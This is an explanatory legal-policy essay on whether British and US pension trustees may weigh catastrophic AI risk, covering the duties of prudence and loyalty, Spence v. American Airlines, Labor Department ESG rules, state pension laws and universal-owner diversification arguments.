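# Can pension fiduciaries lawfully weigh catastrophic AI risk beyond expected portfolio returns?

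## What pension trustees owe, and what "beyond expected returns" can mean

A pension fund is a pool of money that employers and workers build up during working life and that pays an income in retirement. Someone has to invest it in between, often for decades. In Britain this is usually a trustee company whose only business is the pension scheme, and members as a rule nominate at least a third of its directors. In the United States the plan's founding document names the people responsible. All of them are fiduciaries, people whom the law binds to manage someone else's affairs for that other person's benefit, and "trustee" is the usual short name. The sums are large. Private-sector schemes in Britain alone held £1,662 billion for 44.8 million members in September 2025, according to Firman, Bennett and O'Brien (2026), in *Overview of the legal rules on the extent to which ESG factors*, a comparison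 of Canadian, British and US law. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.)

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass deaths, economic collapse or human extinction. Whether trustees may consider it depends on what they owe, to whom, and which harms they have in mind.

### Who bears the losses

In a defined-benefit (DB) plan, the employer promises a pension of a set size, typically a fraction of salary for each year worked, and investments fund it. If the investments do badly, the employer makes up the gap. Under British law, underperformance raises the employer's required contributions pound for pound, and good performance lowers them at the same rate.

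A defined-contribution (DC) plan, such as an American 401(k), does not promise a set pension. The employer and the member pay into the member's own account, and the member retires on whatever it is worth, so a bad investment decision reduces the member's pension.

The employer's guarantee depends on the employer staying solvent. A disaster that struck the whole economy would damage the fund and the employer together, and if the employer became insolvent, members would bear the shortfall. Britain's Pension Protection Fund would compensate them up to a base level, but it would face claims from many schemes at once. DB members are therefore well protected against a poor decade in the stock market but much less so against an AI catastrophe.

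### Prudence and loyalty

The duty of prudence concerns how trustees decide. In *Learoyd v Whiteley* (1886), the English judge Lord Justice Lindley required trustees to take the care an ordinary business man would take when investing for people for whom he felt "morally bound to provide". Modern law expects more skill. The US statute for private plans requires the care of a prudent person "familiar with such matters", a standard that Firman and colleagues regard as closer to that of a prudent expert.

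Courts judge trustees on what they knew and did at the time, and a loss does not by itself prove a breach. Trustees also don't have to research indefinitely. *Prudence in extremis* (Donald, 2020), a study of how trust law copes with extreme risks, cites an Australian judgment accepting that a trustee's resources are finite and that the search for information has to stop somewhere. Both points matter for AI catastrophe, which has no track record. A trustee who looked into the risk carefully and judged it too remote to act on has a reasonable defence, and so, plausibly, does one who looked into it and took modest steps. A trustee who never looked into it is in the weakest position. Pointing out that the consultants had left it out of their report would not help, because the Financial Markets Law Committee (FMLC), a British body that tries to reduce legal uncertainty in finance, wrote in *Pension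 Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024) that trustees must themselves make sure they weigh relevant matters their advisers have missed.

Loyalty requires trustees to put the scheme and its members first, to the exclusion of their own interests. The duty applies to trustees' support for causes as well as to bribes and conflicts of interest. Lord Nicholls, a senior British judge, wrote outside court in 1995 that when a trust is set up to provide financial benefits, trustees who give up some of those benefits for moral aims on which opinions differ widely are not advancing its purpose. British statute also confines pension schemes to activities connected with retirement benefits. Trustees therefore cannot spend the fund on preventing AI from ending humanity simply because they are privately convinced that it may.

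The employer has more freedom when it first designs the plan. In Britain, it can write a ban on tobacco or cluster-munitions shares into the trust deed, and presumably a ban on shares in AI developers too. The trustees then follow the deed. US law generally doesn't allow this in private plans, because fiduciary duties override plan terms that conflict with them.

### Financial and non-financial factors

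Most of the legal argument about what trustees may consider depends on the distinction between financial and non-financial factors, which the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform in England and Wales, set out in reports of 2014 and 2017. A financial factor is anything relevant to balancing returns against risks. A non-financial factor is any other kind of reason, such as improving members' quality of life or showing disapproval of an industry. The Commission thought trustees could act on non-financial factors if they had good reason to think members shared the concern and if the decision did not risk significant financial detriment to the fund. Judges of the UK Supreme Court approved these tests in 2020, but their remarks were not needed to decide the case, and many British pension lawyers think it unsafe to rely on them.

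The FMLC points out that financial and non-financial factors are distinguished by the trustee's motive, not the subject matter. Suppose two trustees sell the same shares in an AI developer, one because they fear that a serious accident would bring lawsuits and a collapse in the share price, and the other because they think the company is doing something wrong. Only the first has acted on a financial factor. Canadian judges look at a fiduciary's reasons more than at the particular decision, so in the view of Firman and colleagues, even a financial factor can lead to liability if the trustee invokes it for some other purpose.

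### Three senses of "beyond expected returns"

An expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A catastrophe can matter to a trustee beyond that average in three senses.

1. It changes the risk around the average, that is, how widely the fund's results could spread and how bad the worst of them would be.
2. It harms members in ways that do not pass through the fund, such as higher living costs, injury or death.
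3. It harms people who are not members of the fund at all.

One event can do all three. Imagine that an AI system helps a small group engineer and release a pathogen that kills several million people and shuts much of the world economy for a year. The fund's investments fall in value. Covid-19 gives some idea of how far, since Donald records that the British, Australian and US stock markets each lost between 34% and 37% within about two months in early 2020. Some members die before drawing a pension, and others retire into a world where food, care and insurance cost more, even if their fund has recovered by then. Most of the dead have no connection with the fund.

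Suppose the trustees could have voted, a year earlier, for a shareholder proposal asking the AI developer to test its models for this danger. They might have supported it to protect the portfolio, the members or everybody. The vote is the same in each case, but a court that looks at reasons could treat the three very differently.

Members' living costs are hard to classify as either financial or non-financial. The British regulations on trustees' investment statements place members' views on their "present and future quality of life" under non-financial matters. But a pension's value depends on what it will buy, and the British government's draft guidance, published for consultation in November 2026, would let trustees consider members' future living costs and the real value of their income where there is a credible financial connection, as Conway reported in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary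 duty guidance consultation*. Higher prices after a disaster could plausibly meet that condition. A member's death is harder to count as a financial harm, because it may leave a DB fund better off by ending that member's pension payments.

Company reporting also has to address whether harm to outsiders matters. Under financial materiality, a fact matters if it could significantly affect the investor or the company. Under double materiality, a principle found in EU law, the investor's or company's own effects on the world also matter.

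### Prudence was never about the average alone

Risk around the average is the least disputed of the three senses, and comparing two portfolios over one year shows why. One returns 5% for certain. The other has a 99% chance of returning 6% and a 1% chance of losing 94%. Both have an expected return of 5% (0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 94 = 5), so a trustee who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them. But a fund that has lost 94% must grow to almost seventeen times its size to recover, while still paying pensions.

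Judges have long held that trustees must consider risk as well as return. In *King v Talbot* (1869), a New York judge accepted that prudent people often gamble with their own money in the hope of growing rich, but held that trustees may not, because their primary objects are to preserve the fund and earn a fair income from it. In *Cowan v Scargill*, the 1984 case that English courts still start from, the duty is to seek "the best return for the beneficiaries, judged in relation to the risks". The US Labor Department took a similar approach in a rule it proposed in March 2026 on choosing investments for 401(k) plans. *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that fiduciaries need not seek the highest absolute return but should weigh expected returns after adjusting for risk.

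Trustees should still take investment risk. Money growing at 3% a year above inflation more than triples in forty years, while at 1% it grows by about half. The FMLC warns against too much caution as well as too little, and a trustee who moved everything into cash for fear of AI would probably be in breach. The old cases establish only that trustees may legitimately consider a small chance of a very large loss. They don't settle how small a chance is too small to consider, or what a trustee could usefully do about a loss that affects every asset at once.

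### Recoverable and terminal catastrophes

Markets, pension funds and most members survive the pathogen in the example, so it is a recoverable catastrophe. Ordinary financial reasoning still applies because some assets will fall further than others, some funds will have enough cash to keep paying pensions, and trustees can prepare. A terminal catastrophe leaves nobody to draw a pension, or no assets with any value.

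A trustee deciding what to buy can leave a terminal catastrophe out of the calculation, because it lowers the expected value of every portfolio by the same proportion. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe during the year, and that otherwise one portfolio grows by 5% and another by 3%. Counting the catastrophe as a total loss, each pound becomes £1.0395 on average in the first portfolio and £1.0197 in the second. Both figures are 1% lower than they would be without that risk, and the first portfolio still ranks higher. The same holds for any probability short of certainty.

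Terminal catastrophe re-enters the financial calculation if the trustee can make it less likely. For a £10 billion fund, cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth about £10 million in expected value. The fund's size limits that benefit, since a portfolio cannot lose more than everything, but the harm to members and everyone else has no such limit. It therefore matters most for terminal catastrophe which of the three senses the law allows, and a purely financial duty captures the smallest share of what is at stake there.

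### May, must and must not

The law may permit, require or forbid trustees to consider a given factor. If considering it is permitted, trustees are protected whether they act on the factor or ignore it. If it is required, members have grounds to complain when trustees neglect the factor, and if it is forbidden, they have grounds when trustees act on it. A duty to consider a factor is weaker than a duty to act on it, because trustees can weigh a danger properly and then decide to do nothing.

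Legal systems differ along these lines. In May 2026 Firman and colleagues summarised British law as requiring trustees to take account of financially material ESG factors, meaning those that could significantly affect the fund's risk or return. On their stricter reading, trustees may consider non-financial factors only if doing so neither raises risk nor lowers return. Canadian regulators have said since 2022 that ignoring a potentially material ESG factor could be a breach. The US rules then in force allowed but did not require fiduciaries to consider such factors when analysing risk and return. They also allowed fiduciaries to choose between financially equal investments on other grounds, a provision known as the "tiebreaker". In November 2026 the Labor Department proposed to abolish the tiebreaker, as Almazora (2026) reported in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*.

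The British "must" depends largely on trustees' own judgement. In a November 2026 written answer in UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026), the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, said that ESG factors are relevant "where trustees consider them financially material" and that the draft guidance creates no new duties. Trustees who reasonably conclude that AI catastrophe is too remote to affect the fund have no further duty to weigh it, but those who conclude that it could affect the fund may not ignore it.

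There are four competing views on where these lines should fall for AI. The narrowest, which US law comes closest to adopting, is that only members' financial benefits count. A broader view, which the British draft guidance supports, is that a danger to the whole economy is itself a financial factor, because a fund cannot avoid it by diversifying. A third is that members' interests include the world they retire into. The pension provider NatWest Cushon and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland argued this in guidance described in Sustainable Investor's *Bell tolls for UK's fiduciary duty debate*. The widest view, to which EU law comes nearest, is that effects on the world count in their own right, even if they never affect members.

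## The view that only members' financial benefits count

On the narrowest of the four views, trustees may consider an AI catastrophe only insofar as it could reduce the money available for pensions. People who hold this view can agree that the catastrophe would be terrible for other reasons, but they claim that trustees have no authority to spend members' savings for those reasons. The US statute that comes closest to this position is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers about 670,000 private-sector plans and roughly 90 million workers and retirees, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

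### The case for a single aim

Members of a pension plan often have little in common except the pension. One may think slowing AI down is the most urgent cause, while a colleague hopes faster AI will find a treatment for her illness. Neither chose the trustees for their opinions about AI, and neither can easily move the money elsewhere while still working for the employer. The only thing they both joined the plan for is retirement income.

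Almost every member would want to avoid human extinction, but members can still disagree about how likely it is, which safety measures would help, and how much of their pension they would give up for a small reduction in the risk.

A single aim also makes trustees easier to hold to account. Suppose a $10 billion fund trails its benchmark by 1% in a year, a shortfall of $100 million. If the trustees' only job was to earn a return at acceptable risk, members can ask what went wrong. If the trustees also had the job of making AI safer, they can answer that the $100 million helped to prevent a disaster. Nobody can check this, because a disaster that doesn't happen looks the same whether or not the fund helped to prevent it. Most other causes are easier to audit, since a fund that invests in affordable housing, for example, can at least count the houses.

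Trustees who pursue other aims may also be serving themselves, since spending other people's money on a good cause can bring them praise, political goodwill or business. The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff address this problem in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020). They distinguish ESG investing that aims to improve a portfolio's risk and return from ESG investing that aims to benefit outsiders. On their reading of American trust law, a trustee may use ESG factors if the trustee reasonably concludes that doing so will benefit members directly by improving risk-adjusted returns, and if obtaining that benefit is the trustee's only motive.

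A trustee with mixed motives fails the second condition even if the members lose nothing. The usual justification is that trustees know far more than members about why they made a decision and what the alternatives were, so most disloyalty would go unpunished if members had to prove that it had cost them money.

Lund, a critic of divestment quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), wants a simpler rule that prohibits considering anything except the provision of retirement benefits. Lund argues that admitting any purpose besides protecting workers leads gradually to politically motivated selling. Lund's rule differs less from Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's test than it sounds, because a danger that could shrink the fund is relevant to providing benefits. Under either rule, trustees may consider AI catastrophe as a threat to the fund's investments.

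### What ERISA means by "benefits"

*Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026) reviews the leading case on ESG investing under ERISA. It explains that the statute's duty of loyalty requires fiduciaries to act solely in the interest of participants and beneficiaries, and for the "exclusive purpose" of providing them with benefits and paying the plan's administrative costs.

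The word "benefits" could be read broadly, to include a secure job or protection from a pandemic that an AI system helped to cause. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014). Employees of an Ohio bank had invested part of their retirement savings in the bank's shares, which lost about three-quarters of their value in the financial crisis. They sued the plan's fiduciaries for keeping the shares. The fiduciaries asked the court to presume that they had acted prudently, arguing in part that Congress wanted workers to own shares in their employers.

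The court unanimously refused. It read "benefits" as financial benefits, such as retirement income, and held that the word does not cover non-financial gains such as those employee ownership might bring. The fiduciaries therefore could not excuse imprudence by citing a social goal, even one that Congress had endorsed.

The case was about company shares, and nobody argued that staying alive was a benefit of the plan. A lawyer could argue that the ruling doesn't apply here because a member must be alive to draw a pension, but that would probably fail. The plan pays the pension but doesn't keep the member alive, and the court tied the word "benefits" to what investment trustees typically try to secure for beneficiaries.

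In *Dudenhoeffer*, the court also held that fiduciaries may generally rely on the market price of a publicly traded share. Members will therefore usually fail if they claim that fiduciaries should have recognized from public information alone that the market had overvalued a share. A member who sues because the trustees kept AI shares before a crash would face this obstacle, since nearly all the evidence about AI catastrophe is public.

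### Spence v. American Airlines

Shares belong to the plan, so fiduciaries' duties extend to how they vote them. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights* notes that fiduciaries may have to make voting decisions and monitor them. Most plans hold shares through funds, and the fund manager votes. *Spence* concerned what the employer must do about a manager who votes to pursue aims other than members' financial benefits.

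Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines and the committee that ran its 401(k) plans on behalf of more than 100,000 members. The plans held about $26 billion, and BlackRock was their largest investment manager. October Three's *Texas district court orders remedies in American Airlines ESG/proxy voting litigation* explains that the dispute concerned shares in the index funds that BlackRock ran for the plans. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market index, so its manager influences companies through votes and private talks with executives. In 2021, for example, BlackRock voted for three ExxonMobil board candidates proposed by Engine No. 1, an activist hedge fund that wanted the oil company to prepare for lower demand for fossil fuels.

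After a four-day trial in June 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled on 10 January 2025 that American had breached its duty of loyalty but not its duty of prudence. The results differ because the two duties have different tests. Prudence compares a fiduciary with others in the same position, and the judge found that American had followed prevailing industry standards in choosing BlackRock and leaving the voting to it. He made clear that he disliked this result and, as Martin and colleagues report, accused the retirement industry's main players of rigging the standard so that they escape liability.

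The duty of loyalty does not depend on what other fiduciaries do. The judge found that American knew BlackRock was pursuing ESG aims through its votes, and that a loyal fiduciary would have watched more closely and asked questions. He also found that American had failed to keep its own corporate interests separate from its duties to the plan. BlackRock was one of the airline's large shareholders, which gave American a reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

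If prudence follows industry practice, a trustee who ignores AI catastrophe is fairly safe as long as most other trustees ignore it too. That protection would weaken if large funds began to assess the risk routinely. The ruling's loyalty finding applies to conflicts in either direction. If the committee running an AI company's 401(k) plan opposed every shareholder proposal on AI safety because stricter testing would hurt the company's sales, it would be mixing corporate and plan interests much as American did. A narrow reading of loyalty therefore forbids casting votes on AI safety to serve either the employer or humanity.

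On 30 September 2025 the judge decided on remedies. He awarded no damages, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the breach caused an economic loss. But he issued a permanent injunction, whose terms October Three reproduces:

1. American may not permit votes, shareholder proposals or other stewardship that serve non-financial ends and are not in members' exclusive best financial interest.
2. The plan committee must include at least two independent members for five years, with no connection to BlackRock or any other firm that serves the plans.
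3. The committee must report to members every year on financial ties between American and the plans' managers. It must also certify that everyone involved pursues only investment objectives based on "provable financial performance" and allows votes only to maximise members' long-term returns.
4. American must publish its own and its managers' memberships of ESG organisations.
5. American may not use a manager that owns 3% or more of its shares, or any of its fixed debt, unless it keeps the people who handle that corporate relationship away from running the plans.

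The phrase "provable financial performance" is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes, because an AI disaster that has never happened has no performance record, and the benefit of avoiding it would never appear in one. American asked the judge to replace the phrase with "financial risk/return criteria", which would have let trustees consider dangers they can only estimate. On 10 February 2026 the judge refused to reconsider. He accepted that American could comply by making its managers certify their objectives by contract and having an outside consultant review the certificates, but the certificates must still refer to provable financial performance. The certificate for votes is looser because it concerns the long-term returns on members' investments, and a trustee could argue that a vote for AI safety serves those returns.

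The judge gave American 150 days to make the changes and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million in fees they had requested. A company can therefore lose such a case at great expense even if its members suffered no loss that a court could measure. Martin and colleagues expect the award to encourage similar suits. In May 2026 they knew of no other court that had ruled on the substance of ESG investing under ERISA. A single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, which may rule differently.

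### The Labor Department's rules

The US Department of Labor's regulations explain how ERISA's duties apply to investments, and its position has changed with each change of president. In November 2020, under Donald Trump, it required fiduciaries to focus on financial factors. Its companion rule on voting did not exclude ESG as a subject. October Three quotes the department's explanation that a factor's relevance depends on whether it is "pecuniary", meaning financial, not on whether it counts as ESG.

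Joe Biden's administration declined to enforce the 2020 rule and replaced it in late 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments*, the department did so because it believed the earlier rule had a "chilling effect" on appropriate uses of ESG factors. The new rule still required fiduciaries to focus on risk and return and barred them from sacrificing members' interests. It also made explicit that risk and return may include the economic effects of climate change and other ESG factors.

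Almazora recounts that twenty-five states sued over the 2022 rule and that both houses of Congress voted to cancel it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, before Biden vetoed the cancellation. When Trump returned to office, the Labor Department stopped defending the rule. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL's Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House* reports that in May 2025 the department told the federal appeals court hearing the states' case that it would rewrite the rule.

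The department announced the rewrite on 23 November 2026. It would add an express statement of loyalty, under which fiduciaries may act only to provide for members' retirement income and financial benefits, and remove every mention of climate change and ESG. It would end both the tiebreaker and a provision that lets employers consider workers' preferences when they choose funds for the menu. The loyalty standard would also apply to proxy voting (voting shares without attending the meeting in person) and to talks with companies. AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), an automated summary of the official text, gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments.

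The proposal would not make ESG factors illegal in themselves. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, describes it as a prohibition on considering them, but International Business Times' *Trump Moves To Rewrite 401(k) Investment Rules* (2026) reports that it would not ban ESG funds outright. The second reading fits the text better, since in AiSeek's account the department maintains that ERISA neither favours nor disfavours any investment strategy. The department objects to fiduciaries' purposes, because it thinks they could use the tiebreaker and the preference provision to disguise personal aims. It would exclude factors unrelated to members' financial interests at every stage of a decision. Even so, a department official told reporters that fiduciaries would "very rarely" find an ESG fund appropriate.

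The change in wording matters less for AI than for climate. The 2022 rule singled out climate change and did not mention AI, so trustees worried about AI already had to rely on the general principle that anything relevant to risk and return counts. The new rule would keep that principle, but trustees would lose two ways of acting on other concerns. First, if the staff of a hospital group asked for a retirement fund without AI developers, the 2022 rule let the employer give weight to that request if the fund met its financial criteria. Second, if two index funds had the same cost and expected results but only one manager regularly voted for AI safety proposals, the 2022 rule's tiebreaker let the employer choose that manager for the wider benefit. The new rule would allow the choice only on financial grounds.

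It is less clear how the proposal would treat a danger to the whole economy. None of the provisions that Almazora, Weinberg and AiSeek describe explicitly addresses systemic risk. A trustee could argue that protecting the entire portfolio from a collapse is a purely financial purpose. The department could answer that a claim so hard to test is the kind of disguise for nonfinancial goals that it worries about.

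Statutes are harder to undo than rules, which can change again after the next election. On 15 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act, which would require investment decisions to rest solely on economic factors. As of July the Senate had not advanced it, according to Ballotpedia. The administration is also pressing proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors on how to vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against their support for ESG causes. Many funds rely on these firms when voting on unfamiliar subjects such as AI safety.

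### State laws for public plans

ERISA does not govern the pension funds of state and local governments, so states write their own rules. Florida's 2023 law is among the strictest. It lets public pension funds consider only "pecuniary factors", defined as those that a fiduciary prudently expects to materially affect an investment's risk or returns over a time horizon that suits the plan. The definition excludes furthering social, political or ideological interests. The same limit applies to shareholder votes.

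The definition refers to the risk or returns of *an* investment. If a judge applied that to each holding separately, a Florida trustee could not vote for a costly safety measure at one AI developer to protect the fund's other holdings. A judge who applied it to the fund's investments together would allow the vote. The law's reference to a suitable time horizon gives the second reading some support, since public pension funds pay benefits for decades.

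Some laws hostile to ESG do not follow from the view that only financial benefits count. In 2022 Oklahoma passed an act to stop its public pension funds from doing business with financial companies that boycott the oil and gas industry. A retired public employee challenged it. In 2024 a state judge blocked the act, partly on the ground that the state constitution reserves pension money for the members' benefit, while the act aimed to help an industry. If a state tried to attract data centres or beat China by ordering its pension funds to favour AI companies, it would invite the same objection.

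### Three trustees

Three trustees might all be worried about AI. One might cut the fund's AI holdings for fear of a crash. Another might vote for a safety proposal at an AI developer to protect the whole portfolio, and the third might cast the same vote to save lives.

The trustee who cuts the holdings has the easiest case, because her reason is purely financial. Suppose her fund has $10 billion, with 30% in AI-related shares, and she reduces this to 20%. If AI shares then beat the replacements by five percentage points in a year, the decision costs the fund $50 million. If AI shares fall by 60% and the replacements hold their value, it saves $600 million. She breaks even on average if the chance of such a crash is about 8% a year, and a trustee who gives extra weight to large losses could justify the move at a lower probability.

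She would still need a competent process, and a court might ask why she thought she knew better than the market. She could answer that having 30% of a fund exposed to one technology is a concentration of risk, and that reducing it is ordinary prudence. She wouldn't need to argue that the shares are overpriced. But the law doesn't require the sale, and because fiduciaries may generally rely on market prices, she would probably be equally safe if she left the holdings alone.

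In a 401(k) plan, the decision is usually which funds to offer. The Department of Labor's separate proposal, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (March 2026), would give fiduciaries a safe harbour, protecting them from liability if they follow a set procedure. PLANSPONSOR also quotes an argument that courts should presume prudence when fiduciaries follow a process like the proposed one. An employer that added a fund with fewer AI shares after a documented comparison of risks and costs would be in a strong legal position.

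The trustee who votes to protect the whole portfolio also has a financial reason, but a less direct one. Suppose his $10 billion fund includes $50 million of shares in the developer, and the safety measure would reduce the developer's value by 2%, costing the fund $1 million. A recoverable catastrophe that reduced the value of the rest of the fund by 30% would cost it about $3 billion. If the measure made such a catastrophe less likely by more than about one chance in 3,000, the fund would gain on average, even though its shares in the developer lost value.

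People who believe that only financial benefits count are divided about this vote. The arithmetic covers only members' money, and supporters of universal ownership, the idea that very large funds should reason this way, present it as a theory of financial return. But the trustee cannot show that the measure reduces the danger by one chance in 3,000 rather than one in 3 million. Almost all the benefit would also go to people outside the fund, as one would expect if the vote had a disguised social aim. Under Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's test, he would have to show that he reasonably expected members to gain and that their gain was his only motive. He could pass, but he would need an estimate of the effect on the fund, made before the vote, and not just a vague memo about risks to society.

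On this view, a trustee who votes for a proposal because it would save lives breaches the duty of loyalty, even though the same vote would be lawful if cast for members' financial benefit. This is so even if some of the lives are members' lives and the proposal does not harm the fund, because *Spence* shows that a court can find disloyalty without provable loss. She might escape any remedy in practice, since nobody could recover damages, but a court could order her to stop and might make the plan's sponsor pay the other side's legal fees.

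Trustees will often have both of the last two motives, since someone who believes that AI could wreck the world economy will usually also care that it could kill people. Read literally, a rule that trustees must act only from financial motives would disqualify those who take the danger most seriously, while letting a colleague with no feelings about it cast the same vote. Courts can't observe motives directly, so they would look at the minutes, the advice and whether the financial reasoning holds up by itself. A trustee with mixed motives and a sound financial analysis would probably be safe. One who had campaigned publicly against AI developers might have trouble persuading a judge that their motive was solely financial.

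This also concerns trustees who leave voting to a manager. In *Spence*, American Airlines lost because it did not question what BlackRock was doing. If a plan's manager announces that it supports AI safety proposals for the sake of humanity, the plan's fiduciaries should ask whether it also has a financial case for those votes. The answer may satisfy them, but not asking would be risky after that ruling.

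### Objections and replies

As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026) opposes the November proposal but accepts that fiduciaries must act solely in members' financial interest. As You Sow, a non-profit that campaigns through shareholder votes, argues that for a pension this means thinking years ahead, and that funds with an ESG label often do so. It cites the department's estimate that the rule would move more than $15 billion out of ESG-related investments, about half of what ERISA plans hold in them, and objects that the department offers no economic proof that retirees would gain.

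Some of its evidence is weaker than it sounds. The group cites a University of Waterloo report on the retirement plans of 12 technology companies. Using As You Sow's data, the report found that portfolios without fossil fuels returned 8.9% more over ten years. That difference is less than 0.9% a year, and it reflects the performance of oil shares in that decade more than ESG investing in general. A Morgan Stanley analysis that Almazora cites also favors sustainable funds, which returned a median of 4.9% in the first half of 2026, against 4% for traditional funds. But the judge in *Spence* concluded, on the evidence before him, that ESG investing is not in a retirement plan's best financial interests.

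None of these comparisons helps much with AI catastrophe, because they measure how labelled funds performed in years without a catastrophe. A fund that gave up a little return to guard against a rare disaster would look worse in almost every such comparison, but it might still be the better choice.

The more serious complaint is that the proposal would frighten employers. As You Sow concedes that the proposal is not a categorical ban, but expects employers to drop ESG funds anyway, even where that harms their workers. The Biden administration said much the same about the 2020 rule. The worry is plausible because a trustee who acts on an unusual risk can face a lawsuit like *Spence*, while one who ignores it does what most others do and can point to market prices as a defense. A neutrally worded rule could therefore discourage trustees from considering AI catastrophe even where it is a real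 financial danger.

Defenders reply that under the rule, sponsors who want to keep an ESG fund need only a record showing that the decision rests on risk and return, which trustees ought to have anyway. The Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, praised the proposal for preserving neutrality. The rule may also have few ESG offerings left to discourage, since Almazora reports that only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, when the more permissive rule was still in force, and that these funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average.

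October Three, a benefits consultancy, points out that financial and non-financial concerns are hard to separate. Worrying about hurricanes because they cost insurers money is a financial concern, and worrying because they are bad for the planet is not, but the same investor can easily have both worries. It expects future lawsuits to depend on whether a particular ESG issue really is financial. AI catastrophe would be harder to classify than hurricanes, for which insurers have a century of claims.

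Another difficulty is that accountability is one of the main reasons for having a single aim, yet the usual measure of trustees' performance fails for a danger that all funds share. Members and courts usually judge trustees against a benchmark or other funds, which works well for assessing ordinary skill in choosing investments. But if a catastrophe halved every stock market, the benchmark would halve too, and a fund that fell by as much would appear to have done its job.

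Supporters of the narrow view can accept this and still say that trustees are the wrong people to deal with such dangers. Governments can tax, license and prohibit, and voters can remove them, while pension trustees have no such powers and the public didn't choose them. The strength of this reply depends on how well governments are handling AI and on whether voting shares amounts to governing. A trustee who supports a safety proposal is using a right that came with the shares, and somebody has to decide how to vote them.

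## The view that a danger to the whole economy is a financial factor

American law has not settled whether a trustee may vote for a safety measure at one AI developer to protect the fund's other holdings. Supporters of universal ownership think that vote is ordinary investment management. They agree that trustees should pursue only members' financial benefit, but argue that members' money depends mostly on the state of the whole economy. Because owning more companies gives no protection when the whole economy suffers, they argue, a competent investor must pay attention to whatever could cause such a loss.

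### Where diversification stops helping

Suppose that each company's shares have a yearly volatility of 30%. (Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they swing.) Suppose also that any two companies' returns have a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they move in step. If a fund splits its money equally between n companies, its variance, which is its volatility squared, is

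σ²/n + ρσ²(1 − 1/n)

where σ is each company's volatility and ρ is the correlation. With one company, the fund's volatility is 30%. With 20 companies it is about 16%, with 1,000 it is about 15%, and adding more companies never takes it below that. The term σ²/n reflects accidents that hit one company, such as a fraud or a failed drug trial, and it shrinks towards zero as the fund adds companies. The rest reflects what companies have in common, such as interest rates, wars and pandemics.

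A fund that tracks a global index owns thousands of companies, so nearly all its gains and losses come from movements in the market as a whole. This is less true of the many older British DB schemes that have closed to new members and moved mostly into bonds. Those schemes depend more on inflation and on the government's ability to pay its debts, though a bad enough catastrophe would disrupt both.

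The American academics James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the theory of the universal owner around 2000. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that it owns part of almost every company, so it bears part of the loss when one company harms others. Suppose an AI developer saves £1 billion by skipping security tests, and criminals then use its product to do £5 billion of damage to other listed companies. An investor that owns 0.5% of every listed company gains £5 million on the developer and loses £25 million on the rest. A small scheme with the same mix of shares gains and loses in the same proportions, but it has far less influence over the developer.

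Under this theory, harm counts only when it affects the portfolio. If only £500 million of the damage in the example fell on listed companies, and the other £4.5 billion fell on households and public hospitals, the same investor would lose £2.5 million on its other holdings and still come out £2.5 million ahead.

Prudence has always covered risk as well as return, and if most of a fund's risk comes from the market as a whole, a trustee who ignores market-wide dangers ignores most of the risk. Trustees should therefore consider such dangers, and the same reasoning supports holding some assets that would survive them better. It doesn't by itself establish that trustees may spend members' money on making a disaster less likely, since the fund would pay for a benefit that everyone would share. Most of the disagreement is about whether trustees may do this.

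### Data centres and American public pensions

*US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI’s Systemic Risks*, a Forbes column republished by Pension Policy International, applies the argument to AI. Trustees of American state and local pension funds oversee $6.17 trillion, and according to the column, neither diversification nor better stock picking will protect their members from what AI companies are doing to the economy.

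The danger here is the construction of data centres. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that companies would spend $6.7 trillion on them by 2030, and industry announcements suggested that data centres using up to 100 gigawatts of power, much of it from gas, would come online within ten years. The column's author fears that this will raise emissions and draw money away from electrifying transport, buildings and heavy industry. The author cites a finding by Ortec Finance, a firm that models investment risk, that failing to cut emissions could reduce American pension funds' investment returns by almost 50% by 2040. The author also worries that cheaper ways of building AI could leave investors with data centres nobody needs.

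None of this concerns an AI system that causes a catastrophe. The emissions argument is a climate argument with AI as the source of the emissions, and wasted capital is a familiar investment risk. The claim that customer demand had yet to emerge is out of date, because AI companies' sales have since grown very fast. Companies could still build too much, however.

The column's reasoning about duty is more useful. It moves from a duty to assess systemic risks to a duty to help change the tech industry's strategy, once trustees conclude that a change would avert those risks. It cites no statute or court decision for the second duty. A Florida trustee would also have to fit the argument into the state's definition of a pecuniary factor.

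### The British regulations

British rules suit the universal-owner argument better than most American ones because they concern the portfolio as a whole. Under the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005, trustees of all but the smallest schemes must invest with a view to the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the whole portfolio. They must also diversify to prevent risks from accumulating across it. A British trustee therefore has much less reason than a Florida trustee to worry that a judge will test each holding separately.

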